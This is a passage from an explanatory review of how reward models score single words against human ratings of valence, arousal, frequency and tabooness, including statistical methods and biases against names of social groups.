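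**Word forms.** The 2013 norms include "killer" but not "killers", while AFINN has separate entries for forms such as "abandon" and "abandoned" (Ecosyste.ms, *@stdlib/datasets-afinn-111*). When a form is missing, the usual solution is to use the rating of the dictionary form. *Making Sense of Sounds* (Bones, Davies and Cox, 2018) used the ratings for "howl" and "threat" in place of "howling" and "threatening". It also used "restless" for "unsettled", which is riskier because they are different words.

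Even matching words by dictionary form can pair a score with a rating for a different meaning. For example, "Blacks" is among the lowest-scoring tokens in R-Gem-2B. As a plural noun it usually refers to people, whereas someone rating "black" may well think of the colour.

People rate words without context, but a prompt can favour one meaning of a word. Someone rating "rock" for arousal probably pictures a stone, but as an answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?", the word is more likely to mean music. Rules for matching spellings can't fix this, but researchers can check whether their results hold without the most ambiguous words.

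**Stems.** Some text-analysis dictionaries list stems with an asterisk, so that one entry covers a family of words. The entry "win*" is meant to cover "wins" and "winning", but it also matches "winter", "window" and "wine". These false matches matter more in a token vocabulary than in ordinary text, because every matching token counts once, however rare it is. The simplest remedy is to expand each stem into a list of words and have a person check it.

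### Ranks, raw scores and the choice of correlation

Once the words are matched, researchers have to choose a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's is the same calculation applied to ranks. Kendall's tau (τ) compares every possible pair of words:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.50 means that the reward scores and the ratings put 75% of pairs of words in the same order. τ is a natural choice for reward models because they learn from pairs.

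Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations usually differ on the same data, so their values can't be compared directly. For bell-shaped data with a Pearson correlation of 0.50, Spearman's would be about 0.48 and Kendall's about 0.33. A study that reports a Kendall correlation of 0.33 may therefore have found the same agreement as one that reports a Spearman correlation of 0.48.

Reward scores are usually far from bell-shaped. In R-Gem-2B, "love" scores nearly seven standard deviations above the average token. A few words like this can strongly influence Pearson's correlation, which is a good reason to use ranks.

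But ranks distort the distances between scores. In R-Gem-2B, the score gap of 0.485 between "love" and "miracle" covers only 18 places. Near the average score, where tokens are crowded together, the same gap would cover very roughly 35,000 places. Two tokens with near-average scores can therefore be thousands of places apart even though their scores are almost equal. Ranking only the matched words makes the differences in rank smaller but doesn't remove the distortion.

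Ties are also common. "Killers", "massacres" and "rapist" all scored −9.312 in R-Gem-2B. The published scores in that part of the list are all multiples of 0.0625, apart from rounding, presumably because the model ran in a low-precision number format. Tied words should share their average rank, and one version of Kendall's tau allows for ties.

In 2025, Christian and colleagues compared reward models with each other using Kendall's tau, and found similar results with other correlation measures. To compare scores with sentiment lexicons, they fitted straight lines to the raw scores, separately for positive and negative words. Raw scores preserve the size of the gaps between words, which matters when testing, for example, whether a model distinguishes more sharply among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones. A rank correlation is safer for measuring overall agreement, ideally with a scatter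 plot to show curved relationships that the correlation alone would miss.

### Controlling for word frequency

Common words tend to be more pleasant, so a reward model that gave words higher scores just for being common would appear to agree with valence ratings. In 2025, Christian and colleagues tested whether scores were related to word frequency in the British National Corpus, a large collection of written and spoken English. More frequent words had significantly higher scores in all ten models with the "best" prompt, in eight with "greatest" and in seven with "worst".

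After they controlled for sentiment, the effect of frequency remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". For the positive prompts, some of the apparent effect of frequency therefore came from common words being more positive. The result for "worst" is stronger evidence that frequency has its own effect, because unpleasant words score higher on that prompt and tend to be rarer.

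A partial correlation estimates how strongly two measures are related once a third is held constant. If x is the reward score, y is valence and z is log frequency:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose reward scores correlate at 0.50 with valence and 0.30 with log frequency. Valence and frequency correlate at 0.18 in the 2013 norms, so the partial correlation between reward and valence, controlling for frequency, is 0.47. Frequency is therefore unlikely to explain a strong correlation between reward and valence, though it could account for a weak one.

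### Correcting for unreliable measurements

The standard correction for random error in two measures, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, is:

r_true = r_observed / √(rel_x × rel_y)

Here rel_x and rel_y are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose reward scores have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.30 with the arousal ratings in the 2013 norms, whose split-half reliability is 0.69. The corrected correlation is 0.30 / √(0.90 × 0.69), or 0.38. With Mohammad's 2018 arousal ratings, which have a reliability of 0.90, the same observed correlation would rise only to 0.33.

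The square root in the formula is also a rough upper limit on the observed correlation. In the first example, even if the reward model tracked arousal perfectly, the observed correlation would be no higher than about 0.79.

A split-half correlation can make this correction too large because it measures the reliability of ratings averaged over only half the raters. The published ratings average all the raters and are more reliable. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full average is 2r / (1 + r), so 0.69 becomes 0.82. The corrected correlation in the first example then falls from 0.38 to 0.35. Researchers should check whether a published figure already includes this step.

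A reward model's reliability is less obvious, because the same input should always produce the same score. But a small change in the prompt's wording can change the score, even when the question means the same thing. Agreement between such prompts can serve as the reliability of the reward scores. If the scores for any two prompts correlate at c on average, the average over k prompts has a reliability of:

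k × c / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

If c were 0.70, one prompt would have a reliability of 0.70 and an average over 27 prompts would have a reliability of 0.98. With 27 prompts, nearly all the remaining correction would be for errors in the human ratings.

This only works for prompts with the same meaning, so a prompt that uses "best" can be grouped with one that uses "greatest" but not with one that uses "worst". Agreement between different reward models is not a good substitute, because their scores can differ for systematic reasons, such as different base models.

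The correction doesn't remove bias. If a reward model gave a harmless word a low score under every prompt, the score would be consistent but still wrong. With few words, the corrected figure can exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. Spearman derived the formula for Pearson's correlation, so it is only approximate for his rank correlation and isn't suitable for Kendall's tau. It is best to report the uncorrected figure as well.

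### A worked example with six words

The published list of R-Gem-2B's highest- and lowest-scoring tokens for the "greatest thing" prompt includes "love", "bliss", "miracle", "pathologist", "rapist" and "murdering". In the 2013 norms, "rapist" has a valence of 1.30, and "murder", the dictionary form of "murdering", has 1.48. Both are close to the lowest rating in the norms, which is 1.26 according to Dodona's *Exploring the Lexicon*, a programming exercise that summarises them. The exercise gives the highest rating as 8.53 and puts half of all words between 4.25 and 5.95.

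A rank correlation needs only the order of the words. The example assumes that people find "love", "bliss" and "miracle" the most pleasant, in that order, and place "pathologist" between them and the two crimes. Only the order of the last two words below comes from actual valence ratings:

| Word | Reward score | Reward rank | Valence rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 4.344 | 1 | 1 (assumed) | 0 |
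| bliss | 3.922 | 2 | 2 (assumed) | 0 |
| miracle | 3.859 | 3 | 3 (assumed) | 0 |
| pathologist | −9.250 | 4 | 4 (assumed) | 0 |
| rapist | −9.312 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| murdering | −9.438 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 2. With n words and no ties, Spearman's correlation is:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94

Of the 15 pairs of words, 14 are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, so Kendall's τ is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. If people ranked the three pleasant words in the opposite order to the model, Spearman's ρ would be 0.71 and Kendall's τ would be 0.47.

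A high correlation is almost inevitable here because the six words come from the two ends of the model's list. Nine of the 15 pairs compare one of the three pleasant words with one of the other three. A model that got those nine pairs right and ordered the words within each group at random would still average 0.77 on Spearman's measure and 0.60 on Kendall's. A correlation of 0.94 is statistically significant even with six words, but that test assumes all six are in random order, in which case only 6 of the 720 possible orders would give a correlation at least this high.

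Statisticians have a formula for the effect of choosing extreme cases on Pearson's correlation. If r is the correlation across the whole list, and k is the standard deviation of the chosen scores divided by that of all the scores, the correlation among the chosen words is about:

r × k / √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

For these six words, k is about 4.8, so a correlation of only 0.30 across the whole list would appear as about 0.83. This result is approximate because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter, but it shows why lists of top and bottom tokens cannot measure agreement. Researchers should use all the matched words or a random sample of them.

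A rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between scores. "Pathologist" ranks fourth on both measures in the table, which counts as perfect agreement. But its reward score is only about 0.06 above that of "rapist", so the model in effect predicts that people would choose "pathologist" over "rapist" as the greatest thing ever just 52% of the time. The valence of "rapist" is about three standard deviations below the average word. Warriner and colleagues found that people rated some occupations, such as "lawyer" and "dentist", below the typical word, but it is hard to believe that anyone finds a medical job nearly as unpleasant as a rapist.

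"Pathologist" scores 2.8 standard deviations below the average token. Most tokens are also poor answers to the question, so being a poor answer doesn't fully explain its low score. The model may have linked the word to death and disease, or it may have learned too little about a fairly rare word. Scoring "surgeon", "biologist" and "autopsy" under several positive prompts would help separate these explanations. If "autopsy" also scored very low but "biologist" did not, the link with death would be the more likely cause.

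## Reward scores against ratings of pleasantness and intensity

Reward models tend to score pleasant words above unpleasant ones when the prompt is a request for something good, and the order reverses when it is a request for something bad. The evidence comes mainly from the ten models that Christian and colleagues studied in 2025. There seems to be no published study comparing reward scores with arousal ratings.

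### Pleasant words and high scores

Christian and colleagues compared each token's reward score with its sentiment in the AFINN and BING lexicons. With the "greatest thing" prompt, positive words scored higher than negative ones in both lexicons.

Sentiment explains only part of the ranking. In S-Lla-8B-v0.2, the model plotted to illustrate the AFINN result, the third-highest token was "disputed". The equally noncommittal "Debated", "Depends" and "Unsure" were also in the top twenty, ahead of almost every pleasant word in the vocabulary. The twenty lowest tokens included "Syria", "Crimea" and "Venezuela", which sentiment lexicons generally leave out.

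For each model, the authors fitted separate lines to the positive and negative AFINN words. The slope of each line is the change in reward score per point of sentiment. The line was steeper for positive words in eight of the ten models, so a step from mildly pleasant to very pleasant changed the score more than a step from very unpleasant to mildly unpleasant. A t-test on the ten pairs of slopes gave t(9) = 2.6, p < 0.05. BING has no degrees of sentiment, but the reward scores of its positive words varied more than those of its negative words.

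The "best thing" prompt gave the same pattern in nine of the ten models. With "the worst thing ever", negative words scored higher, and the slope was on average steeper among them. But only five models showed this, so the average reversal presumably comes from a few models with large differences.

AFINN may partly explain the weaker result. Nielsen rated strong obscenities −4 or −5, but a swear word is a poor answer to "What is the worst thing ever?" Low reward scores for obscenities would flatten the slope among negative words, even if the model scored "genocide" well above "rain".

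A general preference for pleasant replies could have a similar effect. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), a study of human preference data, found slightly more joy and love in the replies that raters chose and slightly more anger in those they rejected. Tone by itself had only a limited influence, but even a small preference for pleasant replies would strengthen the effect of sentiment on the "greatest" prompt and weaken it on the "worst" prompt.

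Christian and colleagues suspect something similar, based on their search for longer replies. In R-Gem-2B, the best short reply they found to the "greatest" prompt scored 9.445, while the best to the "worst" prompt scored 4.555. This is weak evidence, because the zero point of a reward score can shift between prompts.

### How much ten slopes can show

A slope doesn't show how closely reward scores follow sentiment. For that, researchers need the correlation, which also depends on how spread out the scores are:

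r = slope × (standard deviation of sentiment / standard deviation of reward)

Suppose the slope is 0.5 and sentiment has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is 0.71 if the reward scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, but only 0.20 if their standard deviation is 2.5. Positive words have a steeper slope, but their scores are also more spread out, so they don't necessarily follow sentiment more closely. The correlation could be the same for both groups, or even lower for positive words.

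Slopes do have the advantage that they can be related to predicted choices. In a Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 0.5 always predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring word 62% of the time, wherever the two words fall on the scale. A steeper slope therefore means that the model predicts a stronger preference for the same difference in ratings.

Slopes are harder to compare between models because some models' scores are more spread out than others'. Half a point is more than one standard deviation of all token scores in N-Gem-27B but only about a seventh of one in S-Gem-27B. If the t-test used raw slopes, models with widely spread scores would have affected the result much more than the others.

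The t-test also treats the ten models as independent, which they aren't. N-Gem-27B and S-Gem-27B-v0.2 come from different developers but share a base model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For the "greatest thing" prompt, their twelve highest-scoring tokens are the same spellings of "love" and "joy" in the same order.

Even a little dependence matters with so few models. If n models have an average correlation of ρ with each other, the corrected t is roughly:

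t_corrected = t × √((1 − ρ) / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Of the 45 pairs among the ten models, 21 share a base-model family (Gemma 2 or Llama 3). If the difference between the two slopes correlated at just 0.1 within a family and not at all between families, the average correlation across all pairs would be about 0.05, and t would fall from 2.6 to 2.1, below the 2.26 needed for significance.

The steeper slope for positive words is probably real in most of these ten models, since two similar prompts both produced it. It is much less certain that the slope would appear in reward models from other developers or in those built on other base models.

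### The comparison with human framing effects

Christian and colleagues liken the change between prompts to a finding about people. Researchers asked people about two holidays, one with striking attractions and striking drawbacks, and the other unremarkable. People tended to pick the striking one both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. One explanation is that people give more weight to good features when choosing and to bad features when rejecting.

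The psychologist Eldar Shafir published experiments of this kind in 1993. In one, people read about two divorcing parents. One parent was average in every respect, and the other had strong advantages, such as a very close relationship with the child, and clear disadvantages, such as frequent work travel. Some participants chose which parent to award custody to, and others chose which parent to deny it to. The percentage who awarded custody to the second parent and the percentage who denied it to that parent added up to 119%. They should add up to 100% if denying custody to one parent is the same decision as awarding it to the other.

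FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an online record of replication attempts, lists two failed attempts by other researchers to reproduce this. In one, a large project called Many Labs 2, the effect was small and in the opposite direction.

Shafir himself argues that the materials had aged. In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) asked people to rate the parents' attributes again and found that several once-neutral ones, such as average working hours, now seemed quite positive. In two new versions of the problem with updated attributes, the percentages added up to 128% and 119%. The human effect therefore seems real but sensitive to the materials, and FORRT counts this study as a mixed result.

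A bigger problem with the comparison to reward models is that "What is the greatest thing ever?" and "What is the worst thing ever?" are different questions, whereas awarding and denying custody are two ways of making one decision, so a total above 100% is inconsistent only for custody. A sensible judge would choose "depends" over ".assertFalse" as an answer to both questions, for a total of nearly 200%, without being inconsistent.

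**A competent answerer.** Anyone who understood the two questions would probably produce much the same pattern as the reward models. For "the greatest thing ever", "love" is a better answer than "lunch", but "theft" and "torture" are both hopeless. Differences in pleasantness therefore matter more among good things, and for "the worst thing ever" they matter more among bad ones. A simple formula for such an answerer, where s is a word's sentiment, is:

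score = ln(1 + exp(s))

| Sentiment | −4 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "greatest" | 0.02 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 4.02 |
| Score for "worst" (replace s with −s) | 4.02 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

For "greatest", the score from an imaginary answerer with no framing bias rises by 2.70 between sentiments of 1 and 4, but by only 0.30 between −4 and −1. The pattern reverses for "worst".

Real raters would probably not treat all bad answers as equal. If they had to pick "theft" or "torture" as the greatest thing ever, most would presumably pick "theft", because "torture" is more disturbing. The slope should therefore be flatter among negative words than among positive words, but not flat.

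The distribution of scores also fits this explanation. For all three prompts, including "worst", most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest, as expected if any question has few good answers and many bad ones.

Researchers could test the explanation directly by showing people pairs drawn from the same words, asking which word better answers each prompt, and fitting the same slopes to their choices. If people's slopes matched the models', there would be no need to assume that the models have a framing bias.

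To test for a human-like framing effect, researchers could describe Shafir's two parents in a prompt, ask which should get custody, and have a reward model score "Parent A" and "Parent B" as replies. They could then do the same with the question of which parent should be denied custody. Using the Bradley-Terry formula, they could convert the scores into percentages and add them up as in the human experiments.

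Christian and colleagues also suggest that reward models may be less sensitive to differences among harmful replies because developers ask raters which reply is better, never which is worse. This would be a problem for safety training, which relies on those differences.

There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. In the Bradley-Terry formula, picking A as better and picking B as worse are the same piece of data, so the question's wording could only matter by changing which reply people pick. Changing the prompt also apparently restored five models' sensitivity to unpleasant words, which should not have happened if training had permanently dulled it. A simpler possibility is that the training data contain few pairs in which both replies are terrible, so the models had little chance to learn which is worse.

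### Common words score higher

More frequent words also tended to get higher scores in the 2025 study. After controlling for sentiment, the number of models with a significant frequency effect fell from ten to two for "best" and from eight to five for "greatest", but rose from seven to eight for "worst".

The number of models that passed the test is hard to interpret without effect sizes. With 2,000 words, a correlation of 0.044 is statistically significant but explains only 0.2% of the variation in scores. "Best" and "greatest" mean nearly the same thing and produce very similar scores, yet two models passed the test for one term and five passed for the other, so several models were probably close to the threshold.

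Controlling for sentiment may also have shrunk the sample, since only words in a sentiment lexicon have a sentiment score. Some of the drop from ten models to two could be due to the smaller sample. The result for "worst" is harder to dismiss because the effect remained under the same control.

Christian and colleagues call this a "mere-exposure effect", after Robert Zajonc's 1968 finding that people come to like things more as they see them more often. They suggest that it comes from the base model, which has to learn which words are common in order to predict text. Some of that information may carry over into the reward scores.

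Studies of chatbots used as judges offer some indirect support. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that such judges favour replies from models in their own family. The judges also predicted those replies better, giving each token about twice the probability on average. Controlling for predictability reduced the family preference by 61%, though the study did not establish whether predictability causes the preference.

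*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable, but barely changes its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. If the same is true of reward models, their preference for common words probably comes from pretraining.

**Human raters.** Another possibility is that people prefer familiar text, and reward models have correctly learned this from them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write the reward as:

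reward = true quality + α × ln(probability of the reply under a base model) + noise

If α is above zero, a more typical reply gets a higher reward than an equally good but less typical one. The estimates of α come from 6,874 pairs of replies in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for correctness and helpfulness. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so people tended to rate the more typical reply as more helpful.

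However, two replies with the same correctness rating may not be equally good. The more typical reply may also be clearer, which would justify some of the preference for it. Results for full replies also may not apply to single words.

Common words may be better answers. "Life" and "war" are broad ideas that almost everyone understands, whereas "felicity" might puzzle some readers. This could explain why word frequency matters even for the "worst" prompt.

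A reward model may also have learned too little about rare words to give them high scores when they are good answers. If so, word frequency should mainly affect the scores of good answers, which are pleasant words on "greatest" and unpleasant words on "worst". R-Gem-2B ranked both "felicity" and "sonder" near the top, so not every rare word is affected.

Researchers could test some of these explanations with existing models. For their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from different base models on identical preference data and released copies saved every 1,000 training steps. A frequency effect that comes from the base model should be strongest in the earliest copies and fade with training, whereas one that comes from human raters should grow as the model learns from their choices.

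The effect matters for chatbots because word probability could count twice. The chatbot starts out more likely to use common words, and the reward model then gives them a bonus. Combining the reward formula from Zhang and colleagues with the training formula in the first section gives:

new probability = (old probability)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × true quality) / Z

Suppose a chatbot chooses between two equally good answers, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. With α at 0.57 and β at 1, training would change those probabilities to about 90% and 10%. Repeated over many choices, this would make the chatbot's replies less varied.

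### Newer reward models

All ten reward models date from 2024, and no published study seems to have repeated the sentiment or frequency analysis on newer models. The 2026 study by Christian and colleagues used the same ten models and no sentiment lexicons.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three from Skywork's newer V2 series, for biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty, answer position, flattery and the style of particular language models. They did not test for effects of word sentiment or frequency.

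Their results suggest that the 2025 findings may no longer hold. An older reward model in their study favoured long-winded answers, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because developers had overcorrected for the earlier bias. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Newer models might therefore not give "Depends" and "Unsure" the high scores that 2024 models did, although hedging suits a question about the greatest thing ever better than it suits a factual question.

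The older models are still in use, at least in research. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models for social biases. Two of them, S-Lla-8B-v0.2 and F-Lla-8B-v0.1, are among the ten in the 2025 study.

### Arousal

AFINN and BING have no arousal scores, so the 2025 study can't show whether reward models score exciting words higher or lower than calm ones. "Peace" appears in the top twenty tokens for "greatest thing" in three of the ten models, while "thrill", "excitement" and "adventure" appear in none. Calm words can therefore score well, but a few top-scoring tokens are little evidence of how the models score the rest of the vocabulary.

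A direct test of how reward scores relate to arousal would take little computation, because researchers could match the scores Christian and colleagues published to existing arousal norms without running a reward model. The analysis would be difficult because very pleasant and very unpleasant words both tend to be arousing. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) describes this relationship in Mohammad's lexicon as V-shaped.

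Because of this shape, reward could correlate with arousal even if arousal had no effect on it. Suppose valence follows a bell curve, arousal is a word's distance from neutral, and reward rises with valence among pleasant words but is flat among unpleasant ones. Reward and arousal would correlate at 0.52. If the question asked for the "worst" instead, reward would rise with unpleasantness and be flat among pleasant words, and the correlation would be the same. Someone who looked only at these correlations might conclude that the model rewards arousal whatever the question.

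Real arousal ratings follow the V-shaped relation with valence much less closely. In the 2013 norms by Warriner and colleagues, arousal correlates with distance from neutral valence at only about 0.28. This would reduce the misleading correlation to about 0.14, which is still large enough to mistake for a real effect.

A regression can separate the two:

reward = b₀ + b₁V + b₂V² + b₃A + b₄F + error

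V is valence measured from the neutral point, A is arousal and F is log word frequency. The coefficient b₃ estimates how much reward changes with arousal among words of equal valence and frequency.

If only valence and frequency affect the scores, b₁ should be positive for "greatest" and negative for "worst". b₂ should be positive for both prompts, because the slope is steeper among words that suit the prompt, and b₃ should be close to zero. If reward models generally score exciting words higher, b₃ should be positive for both prompts.

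Another possibility is that arousal matters only for words that suit the prompt. "Ecstasy" may be a better answer than "contentment" to a question about the greatest thing ever, and "massacre" a better answer than "gloom" to one about the worst. Researchers could test this by adding a V × A term, whose coefficient should be positive for "greatest" and negative for "worst".

The V² term is a smooth curve, so it only approximates a V-shaped relationship, which has a sharp corner at neutral. In the bell-curve example, V² accounts for about 88% of the variation in distance from neutral, and arousal could account for some of the rest. Researchers should therefore also fit a version with separate slopes for pleasant and unpleasant words and check that b₃ stays about the same.

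A sample of 1,000 matched words should be large enough, giving about an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.09 between reward and arousal. Averaging over prompts with the same meaning would reduce the noise further. The 2026 study by Christian and colleagues provides 27 positive prompts, combining three adjectives ("best", "greatest" and "most good") with three endings, such as "of all time", and three ways of asking for a single word.

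Taboo words would have a large influence on b₃ because they are among the few words that are arousing without being strongly pleasant or unpleasant. If a reward model gave them low scores for being taboo, it would appear to penalise arousal itself. Researchers could check for this by adding tabooness to the regression, or by running it with and without the taboo words.

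## Taboo words, slurs and names of social groups

Reward models agree more about the best answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" than about the worst. Some form of "love" is in the top twenty tokens of all ten models that Christian and colleagues studied in 2025, but the lowest twenty vary widely:

| Main content of the lowest twenty tokens | Models |
|---|---|
| Violence, sexual abuse and Nazism | S-Gem-27B-v0.2, S-Gem-27B, R-Lla-8B, R-Gem-2B |
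| Swear words and sexual insults | L-Lla-8B |
| Political parties, terrorism and rape | F-Lla-8B-v0.1 |
| Places in conflict, drugs and code | S-Lla-8B-v0.2 |
| Code | R-Lla-3B |
| Words in Persian, Arabic and other languages | N-Lla-8B |
| Violence, mixed with ordinary words such as "semesters" and "airlines" | N-Gem-27B |

Half of the 22 lowest-scoring tokens in R-Gem-2B are words for killing or rape. The others include "Hitler", a swear word, slurs for gay men and for people with intellectual disabilities, and "blacks". In L-Lla-8B, eight of the 20 lowest-scoring tokens are forms of a single swear word.

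Christian and colleagues interpret R-Gem-2B's list as a sign of harmlessness training and the code at the bottom of R-Lla-3B's list as a sign of helpfulness training. But the same developer trained both models on the same preference data, so different training objectives probably don't explain the contrast. Part of it comes from the models' different vocabularies. When only tokens shared by Llama and Gemma models are ranked, code makes up 8 of R-Lla-3B's lowest 20, compared with 18 of the lowest 22 in its full vocabulary. The words that move into the lowest 20 include "murderers", "shootings", "slaves" and "lesbians".

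### Bad things and bad answers

A word can score low for "greatest thing ever" because it names something terrible or because it is offensive to say. Christian and colleagues' rankings of words by the sum and the difference of their "best" and "worst" scores help to separate these two reasons.

A simple model shows what the two rankings might measure. Suppose each word has an acceptability, a, which is how well it works as an answer to either question, and a value, v, which is how good or bad the thing it names is:

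r_best = a + v

r_worst = a − v

Then a is half the sum of the two scores, and v is half the difference ("best" minus "worst"). If "joy" scored 4 for "best" and −6 for "worst", a would be −1 and v would be 5. If "war" scored −8 and 2, a would be −3 and v would be −5. If a slur scored −9 for both, a would be −9 and v would be 0.

Real scores may not follow this model. Each prompt has its own arbitrary zero point, so only the order of words on each axis is meaningful, and a word with a v of 0 is not necessarily neutral. If a reward model's scores depend more strongly on value for the "best" prompt than for the "worst" prompt, the sum also includes some of v. That may be why "love" is in the top twenty for the sum in four reward models.

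Neutral words also tend to have low sums because they are poor answers to both questions. The imaginary answerer in the previous section has no concept of acceptability, yet half its sum is 0.69 for a neutral word and 2.02 for a word with a sentiment of 4 or −4.

Despite these complications, the published rankings fit the model fairly well. "Subjective" is in the top twenty for the sum in nine of the ten models, and "depends" is in five. Slurs, swear words, code and names of social groups are at the bottom. For the difference, "happiness" is in the top twenty in all ten models and "joy" in seven, while "war" is in the bottom twenty in eight. (R-Lla-8B and F-Lla-8B-v0.1 have more down-to-earth tastes, with "pizza", "bacon" and "kittens" near the top.)

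No slur, swear word or name of an ethnic, religious or sexual group is in any model's bottom twenty when words are ranked by their "best" score minus their "worst" score. If a reward model had learned that a group was among the worst things in the world, the group's name should score high for "worst" and low for "best", which would put it near "war" in this ranking. The models instead give these words low scores for both questions.

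### Offensive words and restricted words

People distinguish words that offend them from words that are only out of place in some settings. In the 17-country study, Sulpizio and colleagues found the largest gaps between tabooness and offensiveness for "sex" and "vagina". Roest and colleagues found that Dutch students rated the words for "erection", "orgasm" and "sperm" as taboo but not very insulting. Of the words with an average tabooness of at least 2 out of 7, 19 were on the pleasant side of the valence scale.

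The published lists only partly show whether reward models make the same distinction. The bottom twenty words for the sum include slurs or swear words in four models, but "sex" in none. This suggests that the models penalise offensive words more, though "sex" could still rank very low without reaching the bottom twenty. The bottom twenty for S-Gem-27B-v0.2 include "erectile", a medical word that few people would find offensive.

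A chatbot trained with a reward model that penalised every taboo word would learn to avoid plain language about sexual health.

Words for sexual violence and words for killing also score low on different measures. Words such as "raping", "molest" and "underage" are in the bottom twenty for the sum in four models, even though sexual violence is a reasonable answer to "What is the worst thing ever?" "Murder", "torture" and "genocide" are instead at the bottom for the difference. The models therefore seem to score killing as bad but mentionable, and sexual abuse as something to avoid mentioning.

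Human ratings show a similar pattern. Sulpizio and colleagues found that words for sexual violence and abuse were especially prominent among the most taboo. In the Dutch norms, very unpleasant, exciting words like "murder" and "war" had an average tabooness of 2.31, compared with 3.59 for taboo words and 1.05 for neutral ones.

Human ratings and reward model scores also show a similar pattern for words about women. Sulpizio and colleagues found that people rated vulgar words for female genitals and insults about women's sexual behaviour worse than their male counterparts. Three reward models have such words about women in their bottom twenty for the sum, and none of the bottom twenties includes a vulgar counterpart for men. This is only suggestive, because some of the male terms may not be single tokens.

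### Names that are not slurs

People rate slurs among the most offensive words, so low reward scores for slurs agree with human ratings. "Jews", "Asians" and "lesbians" are ordinary names for groups of people, so low scores for them need another explanation.

In five of the ten models, the twenty words with the lowest sum include names of ethnic, religious or sexual groups. In R-Gem-2B, 14 of the twenty are such names, and "Jews" is the lowest. The list includes "Africans", "Hispanics" and "Palestinians", but also "Whites" and "Germans", so the low scores are not limited to minorities. In R-Lla-3B, half of the twenty are names of ethnic, religious, sexual or political groups, including "Muslims", "Mexicans", "gays" and "Republicans".

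Christian and colleagues got a similar result when they searched for longer replies. The lowest-scoring two-token replies they found for R-Gem-2B included "Jews" after a fragment of code for the "greatest" prompt (−11.164) and "Jews" after a different fragment for the "worst" prompt (−11.922).

Some of these scores are reasonable. Calling any ethnic group the worst thing ever is hateful, so a low score on the "worst" prompt is correct, and calling "Whites" the greatest thing ever is nearly as bad. Group names are also fairly neutral nouns, which tend to have low sums. Neutrality may explain much of N-Gem-27B's bottom twenty, which includes "Arabs" and "Tibetan" alongside "counties", "peninsula" and "deposits", but it can't explain R-Gem-2B's, in which all twenty tokens are group names, sexual terms or slurs.

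The "greatest thing" ranking is a fairer test of whether a model devalues social groups, because it leaves out the "worst" scores. Only three models have names of social groups among their lowest twenty or so tokens on that ranking. R-Gem-2B has "blacks", R-Lla-3B has "homosexual" and "homosexuals", and F-Lla-8B-v0.1 has "Democrats", "Republicans" and a fragment of "lesbian". Two of the three come from the same developer. The evidence that reward models devalue social groups as answers to a positive question is therefore narrower than the sum rankings suggest.

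R-Lla-3B gave "homosexuals" a score of −11.31, the second-lowest of about 128,000 tokens and below "jihadists" (−11.06) and "raping" (−10.68). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply that people would choose "raping" over "homosexuals" as the greatest thing ever 65% of the time. Reward models are poor at ranking very bad answers, so the exact percentage means little, but the order is still troubling because no reasonable set of raters would produce it.

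R-Gem-2B also barely separates group names from slurs. It scored "blacks" at −9.250 and a slur for gay men at −9.500, a gap that implies people would choose "blacks" over the slur 56% of the time.

The line between a name and a slur is not always clear. The racial slurs on Roest and colleagues' list include a Dutch word for a first- or second-generation immigrant. Many English speakers find "blacks" and "homosexuals" dated or hostile as nouns, so human raters might also rate them low. That would not explain the low scores for "Jews" or "Asians", or why reward models in one comparison ranked "Black people" far lower than public voters did.

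### How harmlessness training could lower a name's score

Christian and colleagues suggest that group names appear disproportionately in the replies that raters reject as unsafe. For example, a prompt might invite a joke about an ethnic group. One reply tells the joke and names the group, and the other declines without naming it. Raters pick the second reply, and training lowers the score of the first. Over many such pairs, the model could learn to give lower scores to the name itself.

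The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a Bradley-Terry model that only checks whether a reply contains the name. Training would give the name a score of:

ln(pairs with the name only in the chosen reply / pairs with the name only in the rejected reply)

If the name appeared only in the chosen reply in 100 pairs and only in the rejected reply in 300, its score would be ln(1/3), or −1.10. A reply with the name would then beat one without it 25% of the time.

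A reward model normally scores full replies, so it can learn to penalize a word in an insult but not in a history lesson. A one-word reply lacks that context, so its score may exaggerate a penalty that mostly disappears in full replies.

Christian and colleagues cite studies from 2018 and 2019 in which hate-speech classifiers had a similar problem, flagging harmless text that contained words such as "Muslim" or "mosque". These words had appeared often in hateful training examples and rarely in neutral or positive ones.

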